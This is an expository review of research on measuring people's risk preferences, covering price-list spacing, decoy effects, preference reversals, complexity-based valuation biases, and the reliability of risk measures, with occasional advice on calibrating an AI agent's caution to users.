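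Choices between gambles also depended on the other options on offer, even though the players had nothing to estimate. Another 91 people each picked one gamble to play from all or half of a table that ran from a 50% chance of £50 to a 95% chance of £5, in steps of five points and £5. Of the 30 people who saw all ten gambles, 19 chose a 70% chance of £30 or something safer. A second group saw only the five riskiest, of which the 70% chance of £30 was the safest. If they had picked the gamble closest to their favourite from the full table, about 63% would have chosen it, but only 5 of about 30 did. A third group saw only the five safest, and the pattern of its choices was not detectably different from the second group's. Someone with square-root utility would choose a 65% chance of £35 from the full table and the riskiest gamble from the safe half, but few people behaved this way.

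Earlier questions mattered much less. In one experiment, two groups answered a common set of questions. People whose other questions favoured the sure sum chose the gamble 53% of the time in the common set, compared with 47% for people whose other questions favoured the gamble. The difference was in the expected direction but not significant, and with 35 participants the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of 14 points or more. A separate test detected no effect of the previous gamble on the next valuation.

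That result is hard for decision by sampling to explain if recent gambles are supposed to fill the remembered sample. But Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, found that the utility and weighting curves they fitted to people's choices changed systematically with the set of questions. The two results could both be right if the influence of earlier gambles builds up slowly. Fitted curves can also change when nobody's preferences have, because a slightly wrong formula will have different best-fitting parameters for different questions.

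The effect of surrounding options also depends on the type of answer people give. Stewart and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum presented the same gambles among mostly poor or mostly good ones. People rated the gambles as clearly more attractive when the others were mostly poor, but the prices they would pay for simple gambles barely changed. Ratings have no unit, so people have to take their scale from the other gambles, whereas a dollar means the same thing in every question. Context does affect prices when people choose them from a list. *Relativistic financial decisions* reports that judgements were also relative in realistic questions about retirement saving and investment risk.

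### Spacing the sure amounts

If people use the list of sure sums to judge what a gamble is worth, the spacing of those sums should affect their answers. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 procedure used logarithmic steps, which put the sums closer together at the low end. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, argue that this spacing created the fourfold pattern. For a 1% chance of £400, worth £4 on average, five of the seven logarithmic sums are above £4. For a 99% chance of £400, worth £396 on average, six of the seven are below £396.

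In the experiment, 240 people in Britain saw both kinds of list. Half chose between sure gains and a chance of winning £400, and half chose between sure losses and a chance of losing £400. The linear lists had three sums above the gamble's average, three below and one equal to it. The table shows the share of valuations that counted as risk averse.

| Gamble | Logarithmic list | Linear list |
|---|---|---|
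| Gain, 1–25% chance | 31% | 87% on average for all gains |
| Gain, 50–99% chance | 82% | (same) |
| Loss, 1–25% chance | 68% | 21% on average for all losses |
| Loss, 50–99% chance | 19% | (same) |

With logarithmic lists, the difference between low and high chances was about 1.5 standard deviations for both gains and losses. With linear lists, there was no significant difference. People were cautious about gains and took risks with losses, whatever the odds.

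Part of this comes from the scoring. Kusev and colleagues used the same midpoint rule as the 1992 experiment, and the two largest sure amounts in the logarithmically spaced list were £147.30 and £400. Anyone who refused £147.30 and accepted £400 was recorded as valuing the gamble at about £274, even if they would have refused a sure £399. Because £274 is below the average payoff for a 75%, 90%, 95% or 99% chance of £400, they counted as risk averse at four of the five high probabilities. The same arithmetic makes people look risk seeking for likely losses.

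The scoring can't so easily explain the linear results for unlikely gains. With prospect theory's median parameters from 1992, a 1% chance of £400 is worth about £15, so the theory predicts that people would refuse every sum on a list that stopped at £7.60. Most apparently accepted less than £4. Either they don't overvalue small chances in the way prospect theory claims, or the list lowered their answers.

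Kusev and colleagues overstate their case when they call the logarithmic spacing the sole reason for the fourfold pattern. The 1992 experiment followed each logarithmic list with a finer, linear one around the point where the student had switched, so the wide gaps did not determine the final values. The pattern also appeared when Harbaugh's students wrote down prices without a list. A developer who uses lists should still give different groups lists with different ranges and spacing, since differences between the groups' answers show how much the list affected them.

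### Decoys

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the choice between the others. Suppose people choose between an 80% chance of $20 and a 40% chance of $40, and the experimenter adds a 35% chance of $30. The new gamble is a decoy because it has both a lower probability and a smaller prize than the 40% chance of $40, but a larger prize than the 80% chance of $20. The attraction effect is a rise in the share of people who choose the option that beats the decoy, which here is the 40% chance of $40.

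Ranking produces this effect if people score each gamble's prize and probability separately, by the share of rivals it beats, and add the two scores. Without the decoy, the 80% chance of $20 and the 40% chance of $40 each win on one attribute, so both score 1. With the decoy, the 80% chance of $20 still scores 1, because it beats both rivals on probability and neither on the prize. The 40% chance of $40 now scores 1.5, because it beats both rivals on the prize and one of the two on probability. Another explanation is that the decoy provides one easy comparison among several hard ones.

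Ordinary response noise cannot produce a decoy effect. In the logistic model, a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones, so if the share choosing the $40 gamble rises after the decoy is added, the decoy must have changed how people value the gambles.

There is less evidence that surrounding options affect choices among gambles than among consumer goods. Stewart and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment in which the set of options changed which gamble people chose, an unpublished study by Payne, Bettman and Simonson. In that study, adding a dominated gamble to a pair of three-outcome gambles significantly increased the share of people who chose the gamble that dominated it. An older study by MacCrimmon, Stanbury and Wehrung found that 9 of 40 people ranked the same two gambles differently when the other three in the set changed. Stewart and colleagues treat that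 result as very tentative because a small fluctuation in someone's attitude to risk could have the same effect.

### Worth less than its worst outcome

In all the theories so far, a gamble is worth at least as much as its worst outcome seen in the same context. Gneezy, List and Wu reported an exception in 2006. People would pay $38 on average for a $50 gift voucher, but only $28 for a lottery that paid either a $50 or a $100 voucher with equal chances. The researchers call this the uncertainty effect. They found it again in other comparisons:

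| Item | Price of the worse item | Price of the better item | Price of an even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop vouchers for $50 and $100 | $26.10 | $45.00 | $16.12 |
| Baseball cards, sold to experienced traders | $52.72 | $65.02 | $34.09 |

Neither a curved utility function nor probability weighting can explain these prices, because both place a lottery's value between its two outcomes.

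In 2009, Keren and Willemsen, and separately Rydval and colleagues, argued that participants had misunderstood the lottery. Some may have thought, for example, that they could end up with nothing. To explain the low prices, the misunderstanding would have to be common. If everyone who understood the lottery paid at least $38 on average, more than a quarter of participants would have to bid zero to bring the average down to $28, and the share would be larger if confused participants bid more than zero. Simonsohn rewrote the instructions in 2009 and still found the effect, and other teams have replicated it since. Confusion may explain some of the low prices but is unlikely to explain all of them.

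Later work suggests that people dislike the transaction more than the risk. Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein found in 2013 that the wording affected what people would pay for an uncertain item but not what they would accept to give it up. They attributed this to an aversion to things described as lotteries or gambles, which sound like bad deals. Simonsohn also moved toward this view in 2018, when he and Mislavsky proposed that any odd, unexplained feature lowers what people will pay, which would apply to buying a coin toss to get a gift voucher.

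If that is right, a developer who calls waiting for the sale "a gamble" may record a dislike of the word and make the agent cautious because of it. A fairer question would describe both plans as ordinary ways of buying a ticket and explain why one price is uncertain.

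## Whether one stable preference lies behind both formats

People's choices are inconsistent with the prices they give, and both change with the wording and the other options shown. Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from this.

One view is that people have no settled preference to report. They construct one when asked, using a method that depends on the question, such as adjusting downwards from the prize when pricing a bet. Slovic, Lichtenstein, Tversky and Thaler all defended versions of this view.

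A second explanation is that each person has one preference, but random errors hide it, and these errors differ in size between choosing and pricing. A third is that each person has one preference, but hard questions push their answers in a predictable direction.

How a developer should use people's answers to set an agent's level of caution depends on why choosing and pricing disagree. Averaging repeated answers reduces random errors but does not remove a bias caused by difficulty, which requires easier questions or a correction. If people construct their preferences when asked, there is no single underlying preference to recover, and the developer has to decide on other grounds which format to rely on.

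The claim that people construct their preferences applies when they have to trade a better chance of winning against a bigger prize. Nobody has to construct a preference for $10 over $9. Constructed answers can still be repeatable, because someone who always applies the same rule of thumb will give the same price every time. Consistency within one format is therefore weak evidence of a preference, and agreement between formats is better evidence.

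### The same preference with different noise

How much agreement should we expect, though? O'Donoghue and colleagues show that one stable preference can produce quite different answers in the two formats. In their model, a person values a lottery at y*, and each format adds its own error. Offered a choice between the lottery and a sure amount y, the person takes y if it exceeds y* + ε_c. Asked for a valuation, the person states y* + ε_v. So

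P(choose y) = F_c(y − y*) and P(state a value below y) = F_v(y − y*),

where F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the two errors.

Suppose a lottery is truly worth $15 to someone, and the alternative is a sure $14. This person's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $1 in valuations. The $1 difference is a quarter of a standard deviation in choices and a full one in valuations, so the person takes the $14 in about 40% of choices but values the lottery below $14 only about 16% of the time. An experimenter comparing the two figures would conclude that choosing makes people more cautious, even though the preference is the same in both formats.

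If the errors are independent, this person will choose the $14 but price the lottery above it 34% of the time, and do the opposite 10% of the time. The classic reversal experiments found the same lopsided pattern. With a sure $16, the person takes the sure amount in 60% of choices but prices the lottery below it 84% of the time, so pricing now seems to make people more cautious than choosing does. The direction of the difference depends on where the experimenter sets the sure amount.

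People in an experiment also differ in their preferences and possibly in how noisy their answers are, so what a stable preference predicts depends on what else we assume. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived a test for each set of assumptions and applied these tests to two collections of data. The first has 323 earlier experiments, nearly all from research on preference reversals, plus nine comparisons between single choices and price lists. The second has 424 comparisons from the two studies by McGranaghan's team, in which the same people chose and gave valuations. The table compares the share of people choosing the safer option with the share whose valuations favour it.

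| Assumptions besides a stable preference | What the two shares should do | Earlier experiments that reject this | Newer experiments that reject this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors have the same distribution in both formats | Be equal | 67% | 55% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are symmetric around their average | Fall on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences | Avoid the most lopsided combinations | 9% | 0.5% |
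| Errors are symmetric | Differ by no more than 50 points | 3% | 0% |

Earlier researchers used the test in the top row, which assumes that choices and valuations are equally noisy. By that test, people usually look more cautious when choosing. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. But there is no reason to expect equal noise in two different tasks. Without that assumption, 80–90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences, even under the strictest of the remaining assumptions.

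This result is weaker than it sounds because the tests are hard to fail. An experiment fails the same-side test only if the share of people choosing the safer option and the share giving it the higher value are clearly on opposite sides of 50%. If 57 of 100 people chose the safer option and only 12 of 100 gave it the higher value, the experiment would pass, because 57 is too close to an even split. Many reversal experiments use bets that people choose about equally often, so they could hardly fail. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that tests of this kind have little power.

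### What the same person's answers reveal

The newer data allow sharper tests because they link each person's choice to the same person's valuation. If one stable preference lies behind both, choices should follow the average valuation, which estimates the average preference. They did, with people taking the safer option 64% of the time when the average valuation implied it was better and 36% of the time when the average valuation implied it was worse.

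These figures also help explain why choices usually look more cautious. About 70% of the observations came from questions in which the safer option was worth less than the average valuation. If choices are the noisier format, they should look too cautious in those questions, as with the sure $14.

A more demanding test uses only people whose own valuation is close to the amount on offer. How often they should take the sure amount depends on whether their valuation is above or below the average. Suppose the average valuation of a lottery is $12 and somebody says $14. Part of the difference is probably error, so their true value is likely to lie between the two, and they should take a sure $14 more than half the time. By the same reasoning, somebody who says $10 should take a sure $10 less than half the time.

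Among the 3,280 observations of this kind, people took the safer option 63% of the time when the amount was above average, as the theory predicts. They still took it 55% of the time when the amount was below average, which the theory rules out. This may be because the test also assumes that valuations are symmetric, and they were not, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

The last test assumes that preferences and errors are normally distributed, and that errors are independent of preferences and of each other. These assumptions make it possible to estimate the average preference behind each format separately. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran the test on 84 groupings of questions, each combining one valuation with four or six related choices, with an average of about 815 people per grouping. They rejected the hypothesis that the two averages are equal in 77% or 82% of the groupings, depending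 on the estimation method.

If we accept the assumptions, the formats do differ, but not in the direction that fifty years of reversal experiments suggest. Choices were the more cautious format in 54% of the groupings by one method and 48% by the other. The difference depended instead on the type of comparison. The table gives the estimated share of people who would take the safer option if it exactly matched both their own valuation and the average one. This share should be 50% if preferences are stable.

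| Comparison | Groupings | Would take the safer option | More cautious format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount or two-outcome lottery | 14 | 62–63% | Choices |
| Sure amount or three-outcome lottery | 20 | 37–42% | Valuations |
| Two lotteries, neither certain | 50 | 50–54% | No consistent difference |

The first row matches the results of the earlier experiments with single choices and price lists. The second row is harder to explain. The three-outcome lotteries were mixtures that often paid the same amount as the sure option, and people who undervalued them when filling in a list were willing to choose them.

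The standard deviation of answers was also about twice as large in choices as in valuations. Part of that variation comes from real differences between people. If preferences are stable, this part is the same in both formats, so the noise must be more than twice as large in choices.

In the middle half of the groupings, the lower bound on the correlation between the underlying preferences in the two formats ranged from 0.31 to 0.42. The true correlation may be higher because noise weakens any correlation. These results are more encouraging than Collins and James's estimates, which showed no such correlation. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer from the same people. That lets a developer estimate the disagreement between the formats instead of assuming there is none.

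The two averages could differ because people construct a preference for each format, or because they have one preference and something biases their valuations. Rejecting stability in this model doesn't establish which explanation is right. The tests assume that errors in valuations average zero, and there is now good reason to doubt that.

### When difficulty biases a valuation

Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, gave 252 people pairs of lotteries with the same average payoff. In one pair, the riskier lottery was a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In another, the riskier lottery was an 18% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $27. People valued the lotteries on four kinds of price list. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and a better chance to a worse one, should rank a pair the same way on all four. The table shows which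 lottery most people valued more highly.

| What the person fills in | 2% of $30 or 20% of $3 | 18% of $30 or 20% of $27 |
|---|---|---|
| A prize with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A prize with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

No two rows agree, and differences between people can't easily account for this because individuals contradicted themselves too often. Suppose someone truly prefers one lottery, and each list ranks it higher at least half the time. If the errors on the two lists are independent, the lists will disagree at most half the time. Yet 73% of people ranked the first pair differently when they filled in a prize to be won with a 50% chance than when they filled in a chance of winning $40. More than half of people contradicted themselves in each of the twelve comparisons where the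 majorities conflicted, and significantly more than half did in six.

So people don't combine a stable preference with unbiased, independent noise, and one of those assumptions must be wrong. (Shubatt and Yang didn't ask for trivial valuations, such as the prize that makes a 20% chance as good as a 20% chance of $3, but assumed that people would get them right.) Someone who believes in constructed preferences could give up stability and argue that people put extra weight on whatever they fill in. That fits the rows with the 50% chance and the $40 prize, where filling in money favours the bigger prize and filling in a chance favours the better odds. But it predicts the wrong result in the other two rows for the second pair.

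Shubatt and Yang keep the stable preference and give up unbiased noise. In their model, a person values a lottery by comparing it with one price after another. Easy comparisons rule prices out, hard ones leave them standing, and the person reports the middle of the range that remains. How easy it is to compare lotteries x and z depends on the ratio

|EU(x) − EU(z)| / d(x, z),

where EU is expected utility. To find d, line up the outcomes of each lottery from worst to best and take the average gap in utility between outcomes at the same position. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good at every position, so that there is nothing to trade off, and 0 when the two are equally good.

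A 10% chance of $20 is worth $2 to someone who cares only about the average payoff. A sure $5 is worth $3 more. It pays $5 more than the lottery in the worst 90% of outcomes and $15 less in the best 10%, so d is 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 15 = 6 and the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. The ratio rises to 0.8 for a sure $10 and 1 for a sure $20. Below the true value, only prices between $0 and $2 are possible. The range of prices that are not ruled out therefore extends much further above $2 than below it, so its middle is too high. When the prize is likely, the middle is too low.

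With a difficulty setting that Shubatt and Yang use in several illustrations, this person would price a 10% chance of $20 at about $4.85 on average, and an 80% chance at about $13.50. The students in Harbaugh's experiment wrote $4.90 and $12.20. The close match is partly luck, but the model also fits the same students' choices. Choosing between a lottery and its average payoff is hardest for someone who cares only about averages, so the model predicts an even split, and the students' choices looked close to that.

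Estimates of r, the usual index of risk aversion, from those two prices would be about −0.6 for the unlikely prize and 0.4 for the likely one. The person would look strongly risk seeking on the first and clearly risk averse on the second, although their true r is zero.

In the earlier paper *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) used the same idea to explain preference reversals. Difficulty makes a choice between two options noisier without biasing it, but it pulls a valuation made on a price list towards the centre. Changing the units in which people state their valuations changes which comparisons are hard, so it should be possible to remove the reversals this way. In their experiments, the reversals disappeared when people valued lotteries in chances of winning instead of money. Collins and James made a similar change and found that reversals fell by nearly half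 but did not disappear.

On this account, the bias in a valuation depends on how difficult the comparisons are, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one valuation from another that is equally difficult. Cutting all the winning chances to a quarter divides the top and bottom of the ratio by four, which leaves the difficulty unchanged. The bias therefore cancels in McGranaghan's paired valuations, and this kind of noise alone can't explain the systematic violations of expected utility they revealed in 2026. The bias remains in a single certainty equivalent, so the common practice of inferring risk aversion from one is unreliable. A developer could still use prices to learn whether users value one plan more than another, if the plans are about equally hard to price, but should be wary of treating the prices themselves as a measure of caution.

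### Noisy perception and felt uncertainty

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, go further and do without risk preferences altogether, at least for the small sums in experiments. In their account, people try to maximise their expected wealth, but perceive the numbers imprecisely and allow for it. If r_p is a noisy impression of the probability p, and the person sees the prize X clearly, the best bid is

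C = E[p | r_p] · X.

The bid is the prize multiplied by the person's best estimate of its probability, given their impression of it. A sensible estimate leans towards the probabilities that the person usually meets. Suppose those average 50%, and the person gives the impression a weight of 80%. An impression of 10% becomes an estimate of 18%, and the bid for a 10% chance of $20 is $3.60 instead of $2. An impression of 90% becomes 82%, and the bid is too low. With losses, the same errors make people pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss. Someone who doesn't care about risk at all would therefore show the fourfold pattern.

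In this account, choices and bids differ because people perceive different things in each task. When choosing, they have a noisy sense of the lottery and of the single sum on offer, whereas when bidding they must place the lottery on a whole scale of possible answers. The sum they accept half the time therefore needn't equal their median bid, even though they pursue the same goal in both tasks.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 28 people who bid repeatedly for lotteries with many combinations of prize and probability. The ratio of the bid to the lottery's average payoff fell as the prize grew, following nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The model reproduces this decline and predicts that stakes have a weaker effect in choices than in bids. An earlier choice experiment by the same group found almost no effect of stakes, as have others since. The sample is small, but each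 person answered the same questions many times, so the group could measure the noise in each person's answers directly instead of inferring it from differences between people.

If imprecision causes the fourfold pattern, people who are less sure of their answers should show more of it. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, define cognitive uncertainty as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. Neither of them, for example, is certain what share of his savings belongs in equities. In their experiments, as Khaw and colleagues recount, people who reported more uncertainty gave valuations further from the average payoff. The departures also grew when Enke and Graeber made the probabilities harder to read, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. The departures shrank when Oprea and Vieider let people watch several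 draws from a lottery before valuing it.

A fixed taste for long shots would not change with how the odds are presented. These results rule out fixed preferences more clearly than constructed ones, though. Enke and Graeber list uncertainty about one's own preferences as a possible source of cognitive uncertainty. Someone who gives a middling answer because they have never decided how much they mind risk resembles the person Slovic and Lichtenstein described.

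Difficulty can bias choices too. In *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*, Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024) compared two-outcome lotteries with seven-outcome lotteries that had the same average, spread and skew. People were less likely to choose a lottery with more outcomes, while the effect on valuations was smaller and less consistent. People who spent a larger share of their time looking at the complicated lottery avoided it less. Oberholzer and colleagues suggest that choosing the simple lottery lets people avoid the work of evaluating the complicated one, which is harder to do when they have to name a price.

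This conflicts with the idea that difficulty doesn't bias choices between two options. It also fits poorly with McGranaghan's data, in which people were more willing to choose three-outcome lotteries than their valuations implied, though seven outcomes take more effort to read than three. If users reject a plan because its description lists many possible results, a developer's agent may wrongly infer that they dislike risk.

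### Valuing lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, made the most direct attempt to separate risk from difficulty by asking people to value both lotteries and riskless versions of them, which he calls mirrors. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25, paid for certain. It is worth $2.50 whatever the person thinks about risk, and valuing it at anything else is a mistake that loses money.

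People mispriced mirrors, which pay a lottery's expected value with certainty, in the same way that they misprice lotteries. They valued 10% of a sum too highly and 90% of it too low, and did the reverse when the sum was a loss. In Oprea's 2022 draft, *Simplicity Equivalents*, this fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 66% as strong. People who mispriced mirrors more also mispriced lotteries more, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65. Multiplying the payments by five and giving more training made little difference. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes is a response to the work of combining several numbers, and has little to do with risk.

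*Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses Oprea's data and attributes his results to confusion. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. As a group, these participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Careless answers pull low values up and high values down, so they can imitate the fourfold pattern with or without risk. The quarter who made no errors mostly valued the riskless mirrors at exactly what they were worth, but valued lotteries quite differently.

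Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that this result depends on combining a strict exclusion with the median. Among the same people, the mean still shows the pattern in mirrors. In the later *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, he adds that the remaining errors go in the direction prospect theory predicts about three times as often as in the opposite direction. He also denies that a mistake on the training questions shows that someone confused a mirror with a lottery.

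Both descriptions of the data can be true. If 60% of people value a mirror correctly, 30% value it too high and 10% too low, the median shows no bias and the mean probably does. But the cause of the lopsided errors in the data is unclear. On a list that runs from $0 to $25, random answers would overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 (10% of $25) nine times out of ten. The correlation between mirror and lottery valuations is also ambiguous, because people who mistook mirrors for lotteries would produce it too.

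The answers from people who passed the comprehension questions are the best evidence against Oprea's stronger claim. Anyone who can work out 10% of $25 can also work out the average payoff of a 10% chance of $25. If they price the two differently, arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, and their attitude to risk is the natural explanation. Oprea could reply that earlier research found people reason less well about uncertain outcomes than about certain ones, even when the arithmetic is the same. The quarter who passed may also be unusually good with numbers, so their results may not apply to everyone else.

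Simonsohn complains on Data Colada that Oprea's article doesn't explain how complexity would lead to prospect theory's predictions. Models like Shubatt and Yang's now offer an explanation, at least for the fourfold pattern. Neither side denies that people price lotteries as prospect theory describes, but they disagree about whether those prices reflect what people want.

An agent acting on a user's behalf should not pay $5 for a guaranteed $2.50 (10% of $25) just because the user once called that a fair price. If the user's lottery prices contain the same error, an agent that copies them repeats the miscalculation. A developer could check for this by mixing the lotteries with a few mirrors, which pay a lottery's expected value for certain. Users who misprice the mirrors may still have a stable attitude to risk, but their lottery prices are a poor guide to it.

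## How repeatable risk measurements are

Suppose the developer scores each user's caution from a few questions and uses the score to configure that user's agent. Each user's score should then be similar from one week to the next. Psychologists check this with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on the same measure at two times. They also check convergent validity, how well different measures of the same trait agree, and predictive validity, how well a measure forecasts what people do elsewhere. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. Shoe size, for example, is highly repeatable but doesn't measure caution.

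Risk measures often fall short of both of the common benchmarks given in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*. These are a correlation of 0.8 when people repeat a measure after a week or two, and at least 0.5 between measures of the same trait.

These correlations describe differences between people. If nearly all users gave the same answer, small errors would change their order, and reliability would be low even though nobody's answer had changed much. Such low reliability would rule out a separate setting for each user but do little harm to a single setting for everyone.

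### Asking the same people again

The largest body of evidence comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined 33 long-running surveys, together covering 579,114 respondents and 358 risk measures. The measures were questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things such as drinking or smoking, and gambles or similar tasks. They estimated reliability as the share of the differences between people that was not random error, after separating out real change over time.

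| Kind of measure | Reliability | 95% interval | Average correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Gambles and other tasks | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.20 |

Only about 2% of the test-retest correlations came from tasks, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Even investment tasks, the most reliable type, reached only 0.33. Frequency measures ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. A stable behaviour such as smoking need not reflect a stable preference, since an addicted smoker may have no taste for risk.

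Stated willingness may be more repeatable because people can recall many past occasions when they answer, whereas a task records only a few decisions. But the answer has no natural unit. If someone rates their willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10, a developer can't tell whether they would prefer a sure $10 or an even chance of $30.

People's answers to the same task can change even within a single session. Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people’s preferences*, had 96 people in Vienna fill in nine price lists for real money. About half an hour later, they filled in three randomly chosen lists again, without being told they were repeats.

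| Options in the list | What changed from row to row | Rank correlation between answers | Average change in switching row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or lottery | Chance of the higher prize | 0.51 | 1.60 |
| Sure sum or lottery | Sure sum | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| Sure sum or lottery | Higher prize | 0.39 | 1.48 |
| Sure sum or lottery | Lower prize | 0.35 | 1.96 |
| Sure sum or lottery | Both prizes | 0.16 | 1.80 |
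| Two lotteries | Higher prize | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Two lotteries | Lower prize | 0.25 | 2.04 |
| Two lotteries | Chance of the higher prize (Holt and Laury's design) | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| Two lotteries | Chances and prizes | 0.19 | 1.85 |

With nine possible answers, two random ones would differ by about three rows on average. People's answers changed by less than that, but by enough to alter how they ranked relative to each other. Holt and Laury's design had one of the smallest average changes but also one of the lowest correlations, which can happen when most people give similar answers.

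Csermely and Rabas judged four of the nine lists consistent and recommended the one that pairs two lotteries and varies the higher prize. But only about 32 people repeated each list, so the difference between correlations of 0.45 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance. The data are stronger evidence that correlations are low across the lists than that some lists are more repeatable than others.

A more recent experiment found much better repeatability for Holt and Laury's design. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested 97 students in Bari before and after 24 unpaid practice rounds, in which the students rolled a die and recorded what they would have won. The practice rounds were there because people may need experience to find out what they like. Some tasks asked for a single choice from five or six gambles, and others were price lists with 10 or 20 rows.

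| Task | Students | Rank correlation, before and after | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of six gambles | 41 | 0.34 | 51% |
| Choose one of five gambles | 47 | 0.37 | 49% |
| 10-row price list | 42 | 0.69 | 36% |
| 20-row price list | 39 | 0.73 | 67% |

Caferra and colleagues emphasise that price lists, especially complex ones, produced stronger changes in behaviour. More students changed their answer on the 20-row list than on any other task, but a move of one row out of 20 is small, and the list best preserved the students' ranking. Average choices barely changed in any task. On the price lists, students who made more recording errors during practice chose more safe options, which suggests that some apparent caution was confusion.

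The study had no group that only repeated the tasks, so it can't separate the effect of practice from ordinary inconsistency. Its higher correlations for price lists may also reflect the sample, which excluded tasks that students had not completed correctly. The Vienna participants had also worked through nine similar lists before the repeats, which would have made an earlier answer harder to remember.

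### Comparing different measures

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk preference in a day-long session. Measures of stated willingness to take risks had an average correlation of 0.20 with each other. The average was 0.08 among the tasks and 0.06 between the tasks and stated willingness. Nearly all the tasks paid real money, so paying people for their decisions did not make the measures agree.

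Some of the tasks had little in common, such as lotteries, a simulated balloon that earned more with each pump but could burst, and a traffic test scored by reaction time. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared six of the paid tasks from the same project and found rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.34, with the highest between two kinds of price list. Only 13% of people fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with the 9% expected if each task's results were shuffled among participants.

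Individual estimates of prospect theory's parameters were also almost uncorrelated across tasks. The median person gave losses 1.64 times the weight of gains in the price lists, but 0.43 times in a card game. Pedroni and colleagues take this as a sign that people may construct their preferences during the task.

In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan found somewhat more agreement among 198 students in Innsbruck, but no rank correlation between tasks was above 0.4. The students completed two price lists, chose one of six lotteries, and collected boxes worth €0.50 each, one of which hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. Each decision implied a range for r, the usual index of risk aversion. For the average student, these ranges overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 if choices had been random.

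Retirement income should matter to almost everyone, even if students might not care much about a few euros. In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) asked 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers to choose between hypothetical pensions. Two tasks used pensions with uncertain payouts, and their results had a rank correlation of 0.46. A third task asked people to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment at various interest rates, and its results had a correlation of 0.01 with those of each of the other two.

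Goossens and colleagues reproduced this instability in a simulation where half of the answers to each task were random, and suggest that confusion may explain it. The third task offers a simpler explanation for much of it, because both payments were certain and someone who hates risk could make the same choice as someone who enjoys it. The near-zero correlations may only show that patience and the wish for steady income differ from attitudes to risk. The two tasks that did involve risk came close to the 0.5 benchmark.

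### How noise hides agreement

Random errors make two measures look less closely related than they are, which statisticians call attenuation. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part and an independent error:

X = T_X + e_X and Y = T_Y + e_Y.

The reliability of X, written R_X, is the variance of T_X divided by the variance of X. The errors add to the variation in each score but do not make the scores move together, so

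corr(X, Y) = corr(T_X, T_Y) · √(R_X · R_Y).

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.8 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 · √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.4. A researcher who ignored the noise would greatly underestimate how closely the measures are related.

Researchers can correct for this by asking everyone each question twice. The correlation between two answers to the same question estimates its reliability, and dividing the observed correlation by √(R_X · R_Y) recovers the true one. In the example, 0.4 divided by 0.5 gives 0.8. The economists Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv developed a related method that uses each duplicate to predict the other, keeping what the two answers share and discarding the error in each. When they applied it to surveys of Caltech students, the corrected correlations between risk measures were higher than the raw ones.

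The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what noise could explain in the averages from Bagaïni and colleagues:

| Measures compared | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness with stated willingness | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Frequency with frequency | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Tasks with tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Stated willingness with tasks | about 0.1 or less | about 0.26 or less |

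Measurement noise can't explain the gap between what people say about themselves and what they do in tasks. It could in principle explain most of the disagreement among tasks, but the corrected correlation of 0.80 is probably too high, because the tasks in these surveys were mostly about money and resembled each other. The same correction raises the 0.08 correlation among Frey's more varied tasks to only 0.32, and Pedroni and colleagues found that adjusting for measurement error changed their overall results little.

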